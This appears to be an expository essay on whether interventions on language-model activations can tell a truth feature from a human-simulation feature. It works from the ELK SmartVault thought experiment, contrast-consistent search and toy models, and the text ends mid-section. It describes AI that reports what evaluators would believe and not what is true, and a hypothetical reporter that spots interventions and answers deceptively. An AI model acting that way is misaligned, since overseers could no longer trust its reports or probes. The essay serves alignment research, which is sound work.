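# Why output-based causal tests may select a human-simulation feature over a truth feature

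## The two candidate features and the test meant to choose between them

An output-based causal test is a rule for deciding whether a neural network uses a particular internal feature. A researcher alters the feature while the network runs, and counts it as used only if the network's outputs change. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, rely on this test when they make claims about what a large language model represents. One feature they would like to find is a truth feature, an internal variable that tracks what the model's own information implies is true.

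A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, and often from human ratings too. To predict people, it needs a human-simulation feature, a variable that tracks what people would believe or say, whether or not they are right. This feature agrees with the truth feature on most questions, such as those about capital cities and multiplication tables, because people usually answer them correctly. The two features differ on disagreement cases, which are questions where the common answer is false. If a model answers the way people would, an output-based test may keep the human-simulation feature and discard the truth feature.

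### A diamond and two reporters

The two features go back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In it, a security system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that nobody can work them by hand, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos look good to them.

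An action can lead to a good-looking video because the diamond is safe, or because somebody has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor has to represent this difference somewhere in its internal computation, since it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering. The people watching the video don't have access to that information.

An obvious remedy is for the developers to add a second output to the network, a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People have to supply the correct answers for training it, so the developers use only scenes that people can follow, in which a weak AI runs the building and any tampering is obvious. They hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the scenes get harder.

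Christiano and his co-authors described two different reporters that would do equally well at this. To make them concrete, they assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables joined by probabilistic links. The direct translator converts the values in the predictor's net into the human's terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, and a person thinks in categories like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", the translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and gives the matching category. The human simulator discards most of the predictor's work and uses only the video and the action sequence. It runs the inference that a person would run on them and outputs what that person would believe, which can differ from what the person should believe.

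The human simulator and the translator give the same answers on scenes that people judge correctly. If the training set contains only such scenes, both reporters have the same loss (the error score that training drives down), and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues write that, because people produced the labels, the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels."

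A SmartVault that ends up with a human simulator still contains the information about the tampering, because its predictor needs that information to make predictions. The corresponding hope for a language model is that it has a truth feature even when its stated answers don't come from that feature. Finding the feature requires examining the model's internals.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

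A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". Layer by layer, information from the earlier words moves into the vector for the final "in". At the last layer, the model computes its next-word prediction, ideally "Louisiana", from that vector alone. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. The running vector that each layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream.

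In GPT-J, an open model used in several of the early experiments, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers and can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers suspect that models encode many features along directions in this space, so that moving along a direction increases or decreases the feature. For example, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones gives a candidate truth direction.

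A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to read a property from activations. For the statement "Paris is in France", the probe receives only the activation vector at the last token and outputs a probability that the statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. Unlike an intervention, a probe does not change the model.

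**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations during a run. *MURANO* (2026) presents a software toolkit for such experiments and uses it to reproduce earlier work by Marks and Tegmark on a LLaMA-2 model. The toolkit adds a truth direction at layer 14 while the model processes false statements, and measures the shift in the balance between answering TRUE and FALSE. This shift covered 88% of the baseline gap.

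**Ablation** removes a direction. If $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ its average over many inputs and $d$ a direction of length one, the model continues with

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d$$

which sets the component along $d$ to its average and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies this to a direction that tracks which language the model is writing in, to check whether the model needs it in order to settle on a language. The steering runs in the same work have a control that matters for any experiment of this kind: pushes of exactly the same size in random directions. If those disturb the output as much, the chosen direction has nothing special about it.

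**Activation patching** replaces activations in one run with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with landmarks. We run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations of some component. We then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, which is the landmark, whereas ablating the component could disturb anything it carries, including the fact that the text is English. A finer version swaps only the part of the activation that lies along one direction. In the notation of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), where $v$ is a unit vector, the patched run on prompt B uses $\text{act}_B + (v^\top \text{act}_A - v^\top \text{act}_B)\,v$.

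Patching can run in either direction. Copying activations from a good run into a spoiled one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from the spoiled run into the good one tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two results can differ widely. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, spoiling one of them changes nothing, even though both contribute. Real models behave similarly. When researchers knock out certain attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), other heads compensate, making up about 70% of the lost effect in one measurement. So a component can normally contribute a good deal even if intervening on it alone has only a small effect.

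### A few truth-like features, or exponentially many

Fitting a truth probe to human labels brings the SmartVault problem back, since the probe may learn whatever people would say. Collin Burns, a researcher at UC Berkeley, proposed in 2022 to do without labels. He had in mind a future model, GPT-n, that still learns by predicting text but knows much more than its readers do. (Of the models of 2022 he guessed that their truth-like features tracked, very roughly, what a human would say is true, and that there was nothing further to find.)

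His first hypothesis was that GPT-n consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features. Working out whether a sentence is true, or whether a person would think it true, helps predict the next word on almost any topic, but working out whether Bill Gates in particular would think it true almost never helps.

Next, a search could list these features by using a logical property they share. A feature that tracks truth, or somebody's idea of truth, should mark a statement and its negation in opposite ways. The search would find one direction that does this, then look for another that does it but does not correlate with the first, and continue until it found no more.

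Burns thought the model's own view would be somewhere on the list, either by default or after some adjustment, such as a prompt that makes a truthful speaker worth modelling. He put the chance at about 75 to 80%, and most of that probability depended on making the adjustment.

Burns then had to pick the right feature from the list, which he expected to take hardly any information. He guessed one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and did not think ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be very different. If the list held only the model's view and the human view, one bit would be enough. He suggested getting that bit from questions too hard for any person, on which the human view should be near fifty-fifty.

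The tool for the search was contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced. It takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). It records the model's activations on both versions, then subtracts the average over all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. Finally it fits a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability $p$ of being true, by making this quantity as small as possible on average over the questions:

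$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises that solution by being small only if one of the two probabilities is near zero. The formula uses no labels or model outputs. A probe that marks every truth false and every falsehood true therefore scores as well as one that marks them all correctly. Burns and colleagues evaluated their probes using whichever orientation gave the higher test accuracy.

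On the models of the time, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A smaller experiment is more relevant to the two features. Putting a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe was tracking something other than the answer feature, the variable that encodes whatever answer the model is about to give. The experiment could not show whether the probe was tracking truth or human opinion, because the questions came from standard datasets (film reviews, common-sense puzzles) on which people mostly know the answers.

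Fabien Roger disputed the first hypothesis, arguing that there could be exponentially many truth-like features rather than a handful. In his construction, a model stores $d$ facts, each as a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in its own slot and zeros everywhere else, and stores the negation of each fact as the same vector with −1 in place of the 1. Along any direction whose $d$ entries are each +1 or −1, every fact has a projection of +1 or −1, and its negation has the opposite projection. Scaling up a probe along that direction brings the CCS loss as close to zero as one likes.

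With three facts, the direction (1, 1, −1) marks the first two true and the third false. There are eight such directions, one for each way of labelling the facts, and all eight are perfectly consistent. With $d$ facts there are $2^d$, and in this model consistency rules out none of them. Choosing the right direction takes $d$ bits, one for each fact, which is the same information needed to label the facts by hand.

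Roger expected real networks to store facts in groups rather than in this way. One group might be the things that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, and truth would be one particular combination of groups. Even a few hundred groups would give two to the power of a few hundred combinations.

One participant in the discussion replied that this uses the word "feature" too broadly. A network has finitely many parameters, and they limit how many things it can compute. He estimated that a network of width $d$ can have at most something like $d^2 \log d$ features. That limit is large, but it preserves much of Burns's picture, because for a width of 4,096, ignoring constant factors, picking out one feature takes fewer than thirty bits. Roger answered that by "feature" he meant only a direction with low CCS loss, because that is what CCS finds. He allowed that one could perhaps require the directions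 to be "actual features", but he did not know what the conditions would be.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports experiments from 2023 in which Roger counted directions in real models. He ran CCS for twenty rounds, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to those already found. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction reduced it from 92% to 91%. Since combinations of good directions were often good too, he concluded that at least 20 bits were necessary. Even untrained probes with random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets.

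Burns replied that the twenty directions might all be one feature for practical purposes. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will pass between them. One of Roger's results seems to support Burns. Once Roger removed a single direction, the difference between the average true and the average false activation, neither CCS nor a supervised probe could do better than chance. But another commenter got the same effect from artificial data that didn't come from a model, so the result may reflect linear algebra more than what UnifiedQA computes.

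### Why a test of use looks like the answer

Both sides of this dispute needed a way to distinguish a feature that the network computes with from a direction that happens to sort the data. Interventions seem to provide one. If changing a direction changes what the model does, the direction is connected to the model's computation. The test requires no human labels, so it does not reintroduce human error, and it should reduce the number of Roger's many candidates.

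As a rough calculation, suppose that the rest of the network reads one of the $2^d$ directions and ignores anything perpendicular to it. In 4,096 dimensions, two random strings of plus and minus ones overlap by about 1/64, so a push along a wrong direction typically moves the readout about 1/64 as far as the same push along the right one. Most of the directions would therefore fail the test. Those that pass disagree with the right one on only a few facts. Truth and popular opinion also disagree on only a few facts, so the test may not separate them.

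A direction can classify statements well and still steer behaviour poorly, so measuring accuracy cannot replace the intervention. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which the direction from a standard trained classifier steered models worse than the plain difference between class averages. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats a direction that predicts truth labels as a candidate location, and a measured change in the model's decisions as more specific evidence that the model uses it. The intervention also has a philosophical motive, since Herrmann and Levinstein list use as one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

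Researchers already test truth directions this way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes most of its domain-specific truth directions as "causally utilized" by the model because intervening along them made answers somewhat more truthful. According to the post *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, the standard check on safety-monitoring probes is to detect and then steer. The post recommends adding ablation, because a hard enough push along a direction that merely correlates with the right one can move the activations across a decision boundary.

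The output-based causal test checks whether a model uses a candidate feature by intervening on the direction that encodes it. The researcher runs the model on a set of questions twice, once unmodified and once with that direction alone steered, ablated or patched, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. If the probabilities shift more than they do under equally large interventions in random directions, the researcher concludes that the model uses the feature. If no such intervention shifts them, the researcher concludes that the model does not use the feature and rules it out. In Burns's problem, the researcher would then read the remaining truth-like feature as the model's own view.

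Passing this test is weaker evidence than it looks. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that steering work rests on a largely unexamined assumption that a direction's effect on behaviour reflects its genuine role in the computation. Even a direction that has a genuine role can be mislabelled. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, reports what appeared to be an "arithmetic truth" subspace (a small set of directions) in three models. Intervening on it could turn wrong predictions into right ones. Yet on fresh examples, a probe on that subspace recovered the model's own prediction perfectly but did no better than chance at recovering the correct answer. The subspace was an answer feature. It passed because it lies on the answer path, the chain of internal computation that determines the stated answer, and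 anything on that path can pass regardless of what it tracks.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, also gives the standard interpretation of a failed patching test, which is that if the output does not change, the relevant information is elsewhere in the network. That conclusion is usually sensible when the question is which component supplies the answer about a landmark's location. The SmartVault is a harder case. Suppose that training has produced the human simulator. The predictor still represents the fact that the camera is showing a fake, but the reporter answers with what a person would conclude from the video. A researcher who has somehow located both variables then runs the test on the reporter's answers to see which one it selects.

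## A worked model whose answers bypass its truth feature

When a robber has faked the video, a reporter that simulates a human gives the same answer whether or not the diamond is there. In those scenes the test selects the human view and rejects the variable that tracks the diamond. The argument that a language model will behave in the same way has four premises:

1. Training rewards the answers that people accept.
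2. The trained model represents both what is true and what people would say.
3. The model takes its answer from the human-simulation feature.
4. A researcher who applies the output-based causal test looks only at the model's answers.

If all four conditions hold, changing the human-simulation feature changes the answers but changing the truth feature does not, so the researcher discards the truth feature.

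### How well the premises hold up

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves the premise about training, at least for idealised agents. It describes training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent facts about the world, the agent's decisions and its reward. In this diagram, an evaluator forms a belief about the right answer to each question, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that belief and 0 otherwise.

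The result depends on whether the evaluator makes "learnable" mistakes, which are cases where, given everything the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. An evaluator who mislabels one answer in ten at random makes no learnable mistakes, because the truth is still the best guess at the verdict. If the evaluator always accepts a particular misconception, however, that mistake is learnable, and an agent gets more reward by repeating it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training includes learnable mistakes, every agent that maximises its reward is an evaluation simulator, their more general term for the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, they prove only that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce the simulator.

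The agents in these proofs choose the best possible answer under every change to their environment, which no language model does. Part of a modern model's training also rewards correct answers regardless of what people think, because programs can check solutions to many mathematics and coding problems. So the premise is most likely to hold for questions that only people grade.

The same framework gives some support to the second premise. Friedl and colleagues restate a theorem by two of their co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. In almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that approaches full capability must have a model of the world that approximates the environment's true causal structure. The evaluator is part of that environment, so such an agent should model both the fact and the evaluator's opinion of it. But this model may be only implicit, and the theorem doesn't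 guarantee that a network stores the fact or the opinion along a direction that a linear probe could find.

*Still no lie detector for LLMs* gives a less formal reason to expect a truth feature, which is that systems in many contexts should track the truth because doing so helps them reach other goals. It treats whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) likewise treats the existence of truth features as a hypothesis.

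Neither theorem establishes the third premise. The result about evaluators determines what an optimal agent answers, but not how it arrives at the answer. One agent might look up a stored human view. Another might start from the truth and, on topics where people tend to be wrong, adjust its answer to match them. Both would give identical answers, but the second agent's truth feature would be on its answer path. I think the third premise is the weakest, and most of the worked model below is about what happens when it holds only in part.

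The practice described in the last premise is not confined to truth directions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, defines "steerability" as whether the model uses a signal for decision-making. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that readable representations may be epiphenomenal, meaning present in the activations but with no causal connection to the outputs. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke a truth probe into smaller features and found that those best aligned with the probe need not be the ones the model uses, which is a good reason to intervene.

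An intervention can be scored on something other than the answers, though. Christiano and colleagues list several informal signs that a model knows a fact, including a feature that lowers the model's loss by tracking the fact. The SmartVault's tampering variable is such a feature because it improves the predicted video, even if the reporter's answers never depend on it.

### Version A: truth and human view at right angles

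We can work through the rest of the argument by hand. Suppose that a network stores two numbers for each statement it reads. The number $t$ is +1 if the model's own information implies that the statement is true, and −1 if it implies that the statement is false. The number $h$ is +1 if people would call the statement true and −1 if they would call it false. Two vectors of length one, $u$ and $v$, carry these numbers, so the activation is

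$$a = t\,u + h\,v$$

A later layer turns the activation into a score. The model answers "true" if the score is positive and "false" if it is negative.

Since $t$ records a best guess, it can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake, his call is honest but untrue.

The statement "A goldfish can remember things for months" is true, but suppose most people would call it false. This is a disagreement case, with $t = +1$ and $h = -1$.

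In version A, $u$ and $v$ are at right angles and the score is $3h$, three times the component of the activation along $v$. The goldfish activation is $u - v$ and its score is −3, so the model answers "false". Adding $2u$ gives $3u - v$ and leaves the score at −3. Adding $2v$ instead gives $u + v$ and raises the score to +3, so the model answers "true".

Ablation gives the same result. Ablating $u$ leaves the score at −3, while ablating $v$ brings it to zero if $h$ averages zero over the inputs. Yet a probe along $u$ recovers $t$ correctly on every statement.

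The truth direction even does worse than the random control. In 4,096 dimensions, a push of length 2 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.09, while the same push along $u$ moves it by exactly zero. If a researcher has narrowed the candidates down to the truth feature and the human-simulation feature, as Burns hoped, using this test to choose between them would select the human-simulation feature.

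All this assumes that the researcher has found $u$, which is difficult if people are right about every statement in the dataset. Then $t$ always equals $h$, and subtracting the false average from the true one gives $2u + 2v$, which points halfway between $u$ and $v$. A push of length 2 in this direction raises the score by $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2, which is enough to turn a "false" at −3 into a "true" at about +1.2. The fitted "truth direction" therefore passes the test, but only because of its $v$ component. The activation for the goldfish statement has no component along this fitted direction, so a probe that used it would give no indication of whether the statement is true.

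To isolate $u$, the researcher needs cases where $t$ and $h$ disagree. If all four combinations of $t$ and $h$ are equally common in the data, the same subtraction gives exactly $2u$.

### Version B: a human view that depends on the truth

People's opinions usually depend on the facts, so a model might compute $h$ from $t$. For example, the easiest way to predict whether a careful person with a pencil would accept that 17 × 24 = 408 is to do the multiplication.

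Suppose the model works through 100 cases. In 90 of them, people can see the facts, so $h = t$. In the other 10, they can't see the facts and everything looks fine to them, so $h = +1$ whatever the truth is. The score is still $3h$.

If we flip $t$ before the network computes $h$, $h$ takes the new value in the 90 visible cases, and all 90 answers change. In the 10 hidden cases, $h$ stays at +1 and no answer changes. If we flip $t$ after the network has computed $h$, none of the 100 answers changes.

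These two experiments measure different quantities. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the total effect of a change as its effect when it can propagate arbitrarily through the network. The direct effect excludes whatever passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions, measures the direct effect by making the change while holding the mediator at its original value.

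Here the mediator is $h$. The total effect of flipping $t$ is 90 changed answers, or an average shift of 5.4 points in the score (6 points in 90 cases and none in 10). The direct effect is zero. We measure the indirect effect by leaving $t$ alone and setting $h$ to the value a flipped $t$ would have given it. This changes the same 90 answers, so the whole effect of the truth feature passes through the human view.

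An intervention before $h$ forms measures the total effect, and one afterwards measures only the direct effect. Two researchers who run the same test on the same model at different layers could therefore disagree about whether the model uses its truth feature. Averaging over cases makes this harder to notice, because an early intervention that changes 90 answers out of 100 looks like a clear success. The 10 it leaves unchanged are all hidden cases, the only ones where the two features can differ.

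The Alignment Research Center's human simulator resembles version B more than version A. One of its inputs is the predicted video, which the predictor computes partly from a variable for the diamond's location. Suppose we change that variable from "on the pedestal" to "gone". In an ordinary scene, the predicted video now shows an empty pedestal, and the simulator reports a theft. If the camera is showing a recording, the predicted video stays the same and so does the answer. The center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for getting an honest reporter, starts from a similar pair of worlds, with identical footage but the diamond missing in only one.

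The argument is more limited if the human view depends on the truth, because the truth feature then influences most of the model's answers and a careful researcher would not discard it. The truth feature fails to affect an answer only when people can't see the facts, or after the human view has formed.

Something like the late flip occurs in image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies object counting in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. In the middle layers, the object tokens affected the model's count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from those tokens, but they no longer affected the answer. The suggested explanation is that attention had by then stopped passing information from them to the token that produces the output.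 Counting objects is very different from judging truth, but the result shows that a network can keep a readable copy of a variable after that copy has stopped affecting the output.

### Version C: directions that overlap

So far the truth feature has failed the test because $u$ and $v$ were at right angles or because the intervention came too late. If $u$ and $v$ overlap, the truth direction can pass the test even though the answers always follow the human view.

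Suppose that $u$ and $v$ have a cosine of 0.5, which puts them 60 degrees apart. The score is again three times the dot product of $v$ with the activation:

$$3\,v \cdot (t\,u + h\,v) = 3h + 1.5t$$

The scores for the four possible cases are:

| $t$ | $h$ | Score | After adding $2u$ | After adding $2v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +4.5 | +7.5 | +10.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
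| −1 | −1 | −4.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The sign of the unsteered score always matches $h$, so the model never gives an answer that people would reject, although it is less confident when people are wrong. Yet adding $2u$ to the goldfish activation moves the score from −1.5 to +1.5 and changes the answer to the true one. A researcher who saw this would probably conclude that the model uses its truth feature to decide. The random-direction control wouldn't correct this conclusion, because adding a random vector of the same size moves the score by only about 0.09, compared with 3 for $2u$.

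I think it is fair to say that the model uses $t$ a little, since $t$ contributes 1.5 points to the score. But $t$ never decides an answer, and its whole contribution comes from the part of $u$ that points along $v$. If we remove that part, the rest of $u$ is at right angles to $v$, and a push of any size along it changes nothing. If we instead remove from $v$ its overlap with $u$, a push of length 2 along the rest still moves the score by about 5.2 points.

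Comparing directions by the size of their effects can also be misleading with activation patching. Suppose the source run is on a popular falsehood such as "The colour red makes bulls angry", with $t = -1$, $h = +1$ and a score of +1.5. Copying its whole activation into the goldfish run raises the score from −1.5 to +1.5, a change of 3 points. Copying only the component along $u$ lowers the score to −3. Copying only the rest, which is at right angles to $u$, raises the score to +3, a change of 4.5 points, which is larger than the effect of copying the whole activation.

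Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as the truth direction does in this example. No single direction can change the score by more than 4.5 points for this pair, so a search for the largest effect would choose the direction perpendicular to $u$.

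Researchers do run such searches, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to copy by training that choice to produce the desired output. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying a single direction, learned this way just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces instead of a larger one. They conclude that a larger learned effect alone is not stronger evidence that a direction carries a concept.

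A direction can also pass when none of its parts would pass alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how this can happen when a direction combines a disconnected part, which varies between prompts but which the next weights map to zero, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but does not vary. In version A, $u$ is disconnected. We add a dormant direction $w$, at right angles to both $u$ and $v$, whose component is always zero in normal runs but would add six times its value to the score. Take two statements that people reject, one true and one false. Both score −3, so the model answers "false" to each. We then copy the component along $(u + w)/\sqrt{2}$ from the true statement's run into the false one's. This adds $u + w$ to the activation, which raises the score to +3 and changes the answer to "true". Patching along $u$ or $w$ alone would not have changed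 the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether a dormant pathway explains the reported case in a real network.

The Alignment Research Center considers an extreme form of this problem, in which developers train a reporter to respond sensibly to interventions on the predictor. A dishonest reporter could check a fixed part of the computation for signs of tampering. If it found none, it would simulate a human watching the video. Otherwise, it would treat the tampering as a coded hypothetical question and simulate a human answering it. All its answers under intervention would look reasonable, but none would depend on the predictor's information about the diamond. The example is deliberately pessimistic, and no one has reported a model that does this.

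### Version D: a feature that encodes the answer

Before a network produces its output, it may also compute an answer feature $y$, which is +1 if it is about to answer "true" and −1 if it is about to answer "false". In an honest model $y = t$, and in a human-simulating model $y = h$. The output depends only on $y$. Suppose we change each variable after the network has computed $t$ and $h$ but, for those two, before it computes $y$:

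| Variable we flip | Honest model | Human-simulating model |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | Answer changes | No change |
| $h$ | No change | Answer changes |
| $y$ | Answer changes | Answer changes |

The answer feature passes in both models, so its passing doesn't show whether the model is honest. It is also easy to mistake for the truth feature or the human-simulation feature, because $t$, $h$ and $y$ are all equal where people are right, and a probe fitted to labelled statements could find any of them. The "arithmetic truth" subspace was a real case of this mistake, since it encoded the model's own prediction.

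Disagreement cases separate $t$ from $y$ in a human-simulating model, but they don't separate $h$ from $y$, because that model's answer always matches the human view. To separate $h$ from $y$, we have to change how the answer depends on the human view, for instance by instructing the model to give the opposite of its usual answer. A feature that encodes the human view should then stay the same, while the answer feature should reverse.

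Features close to the output also tend to have larger effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score measured how well the feature matched the words that activate it. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely the words associated with that feature became.

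Output scores were near zero in the first half of the layers and rose sharply in the last third, while input scores did the reverse. A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and amplifying it did not meaningfully steer the text. A feature in layer 22 associated with "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. When Arad and colleagues discarded the features with low output scores, steering with the rest worked two to three times better.

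This is good advice for someone who wants to steer a model, but someone looking for the model's own view would discard features because they are far from the output if they followed it. Another problem is that the score measures whether a feature promotes particular words. A truth feature should favour "true" for one statement and "false" for its negation, so it might get a low output score even in an honest model.

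Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that copying the whole state at the last position just before the output reproduces the full effect of changing the input. This holds for any network and any question, so it isn't evidence about what the state represents. Interventions in early layers may instead have too little effect, because later attention heads can compensate for them.

### Four predictions

The worked model gives four predictions about real language models that answer as people would:

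1. Where people and facts agree, both the truth direction and the human-view direction pass the test.
2. In disagreement cases, the truth direction stays readable but moves the answers less than the human-view direction does.
3. The truth direction's effect fades after the layer where the model forms the human view.
4. A context that elicits truthful answers restores the truth direction's effect.

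When the truth and the human view agree, a proposed truth direction can pass the test even in a human-simulating model. The researcher may have fitted a mixture of the truth and human-view directions, the two directions may overlap, or the human view may depend on the truth. A truth direction would also pass in an honest model, so even successful experiments on capital cities or simple sums can't distinguish an honest model from a human-simulating one.

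Disagreement cases can distinguish the truth direction from the human-view direction. In an honest model, the truth direction should move these answers and the human-view direction should not, apart from any overlap between the two. The comparison should use pushes of equal length and measure how far the score moves, since counting changed answers can mislead. In version C, adding $2u$ raises every score by 3 points, but it changes the answer on the goldfish statement, a disagreement case, and not on a falsehood that people also reject, because the goldfish score starts closer to zero. A model can also start at a limit, as in one part of the ally and rival experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), where the model gave rivals no truthful answers even before steering, so the experiment could detect only an increase.

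The prediction about layers assumes that the model computes what is true before it computes what people will think. Christiano and colleagues relied on the same order when they considered penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. An honest reporter could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that the robber takes the diamond. The human simulator would have to wait for the rest of the video, in case it contained a clue.

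They then found a case with the order reversed. A skilled robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then decides whether to steal it. This settles that the human will believe the diamond is safe before it is settled whether the diamond is stolen. In a model that works things out in this order, changing the truth feature would not affect the answer at any layer.

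The truth direction's effect should also fade in an honest model once the network has computed the answer feature. The prediction is therefore informative only if the researcher can locate the layer where the human view forms and show that the effect drops there, before the answer feature appears.

The prediction about context needs one more assumption, which is that the network has a connection from the truth feature to the answer and that ordinary contexts switch it off. We can write this as

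$$\text{score} = 3\,\big[\,g\,t + (1-g)\,h\,\big]$$

where $g$ is 0 in an ordinary context and 1 in a context that calls for the truth. With $u$ and $v$ at right angles and $g = 0$, this is version A, and pushing along $u$ does nothing. With $g = 1$, the model correctly answers "true" to the goldfish statement with a score of +3, and subtracting $2u$ moves it to −3. If training never built the connection, no context will restore the effect.

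A model could also become more truthful in a new context without using its truth feature directly, by simulating someone better informed. If asked to answer as a marine biologist would, it might replace the ordinary person's view of goldfish with an expert's, which happens to be right. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes doing something close to this on purpose. The method trains a model under several levels of oversight so that at deployment the model can answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center objected to a similar idea, in which developers train a model on a series of increasingly careful judges and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The objection was that the model might instead learn to simulate a judge somewhat better than any in the series, who would still miss some kinds of tampering.

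Steering along the truth direction can help distinguish the two explanations if the researcher intervenes after the expert's view has formed. This should change the answers of a model that reads its own truth feature, but not those of a model that is simulating an expert.

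## Whether a belief must affect what the model says

A defender of the output-based causal test could accept the worked model and still deny that the test gives the wrong result. In version A, a probe can read the truth feature, but the answer never depends on it. The defender could argue that a state that never influences behaviour is only information present in the network, not the model's belief.

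Several philosophers make this kind of distinction. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, separate the beliefs *of* a model from the knowledge *in* it, which may be knowledge only for us. A researcher who probes a truth feature that the model doesn't use would likewise be learning from information in the model, without showing that the model believes it.

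*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses informational accounts of representation, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. These accounts don't require the state to affect what the model says, so a successful probe would be most of the evidence needed to show that the model represents something. But smoke carries information about fire without believing anything, so an account of belief needs a further condition, usually about how the information is used.

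### What counts as use

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular. The pattern must carry information about the property, which researchers can show by fitting a probe that works on new inputs. An activation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. And the information must be "used by system S to perform task D".

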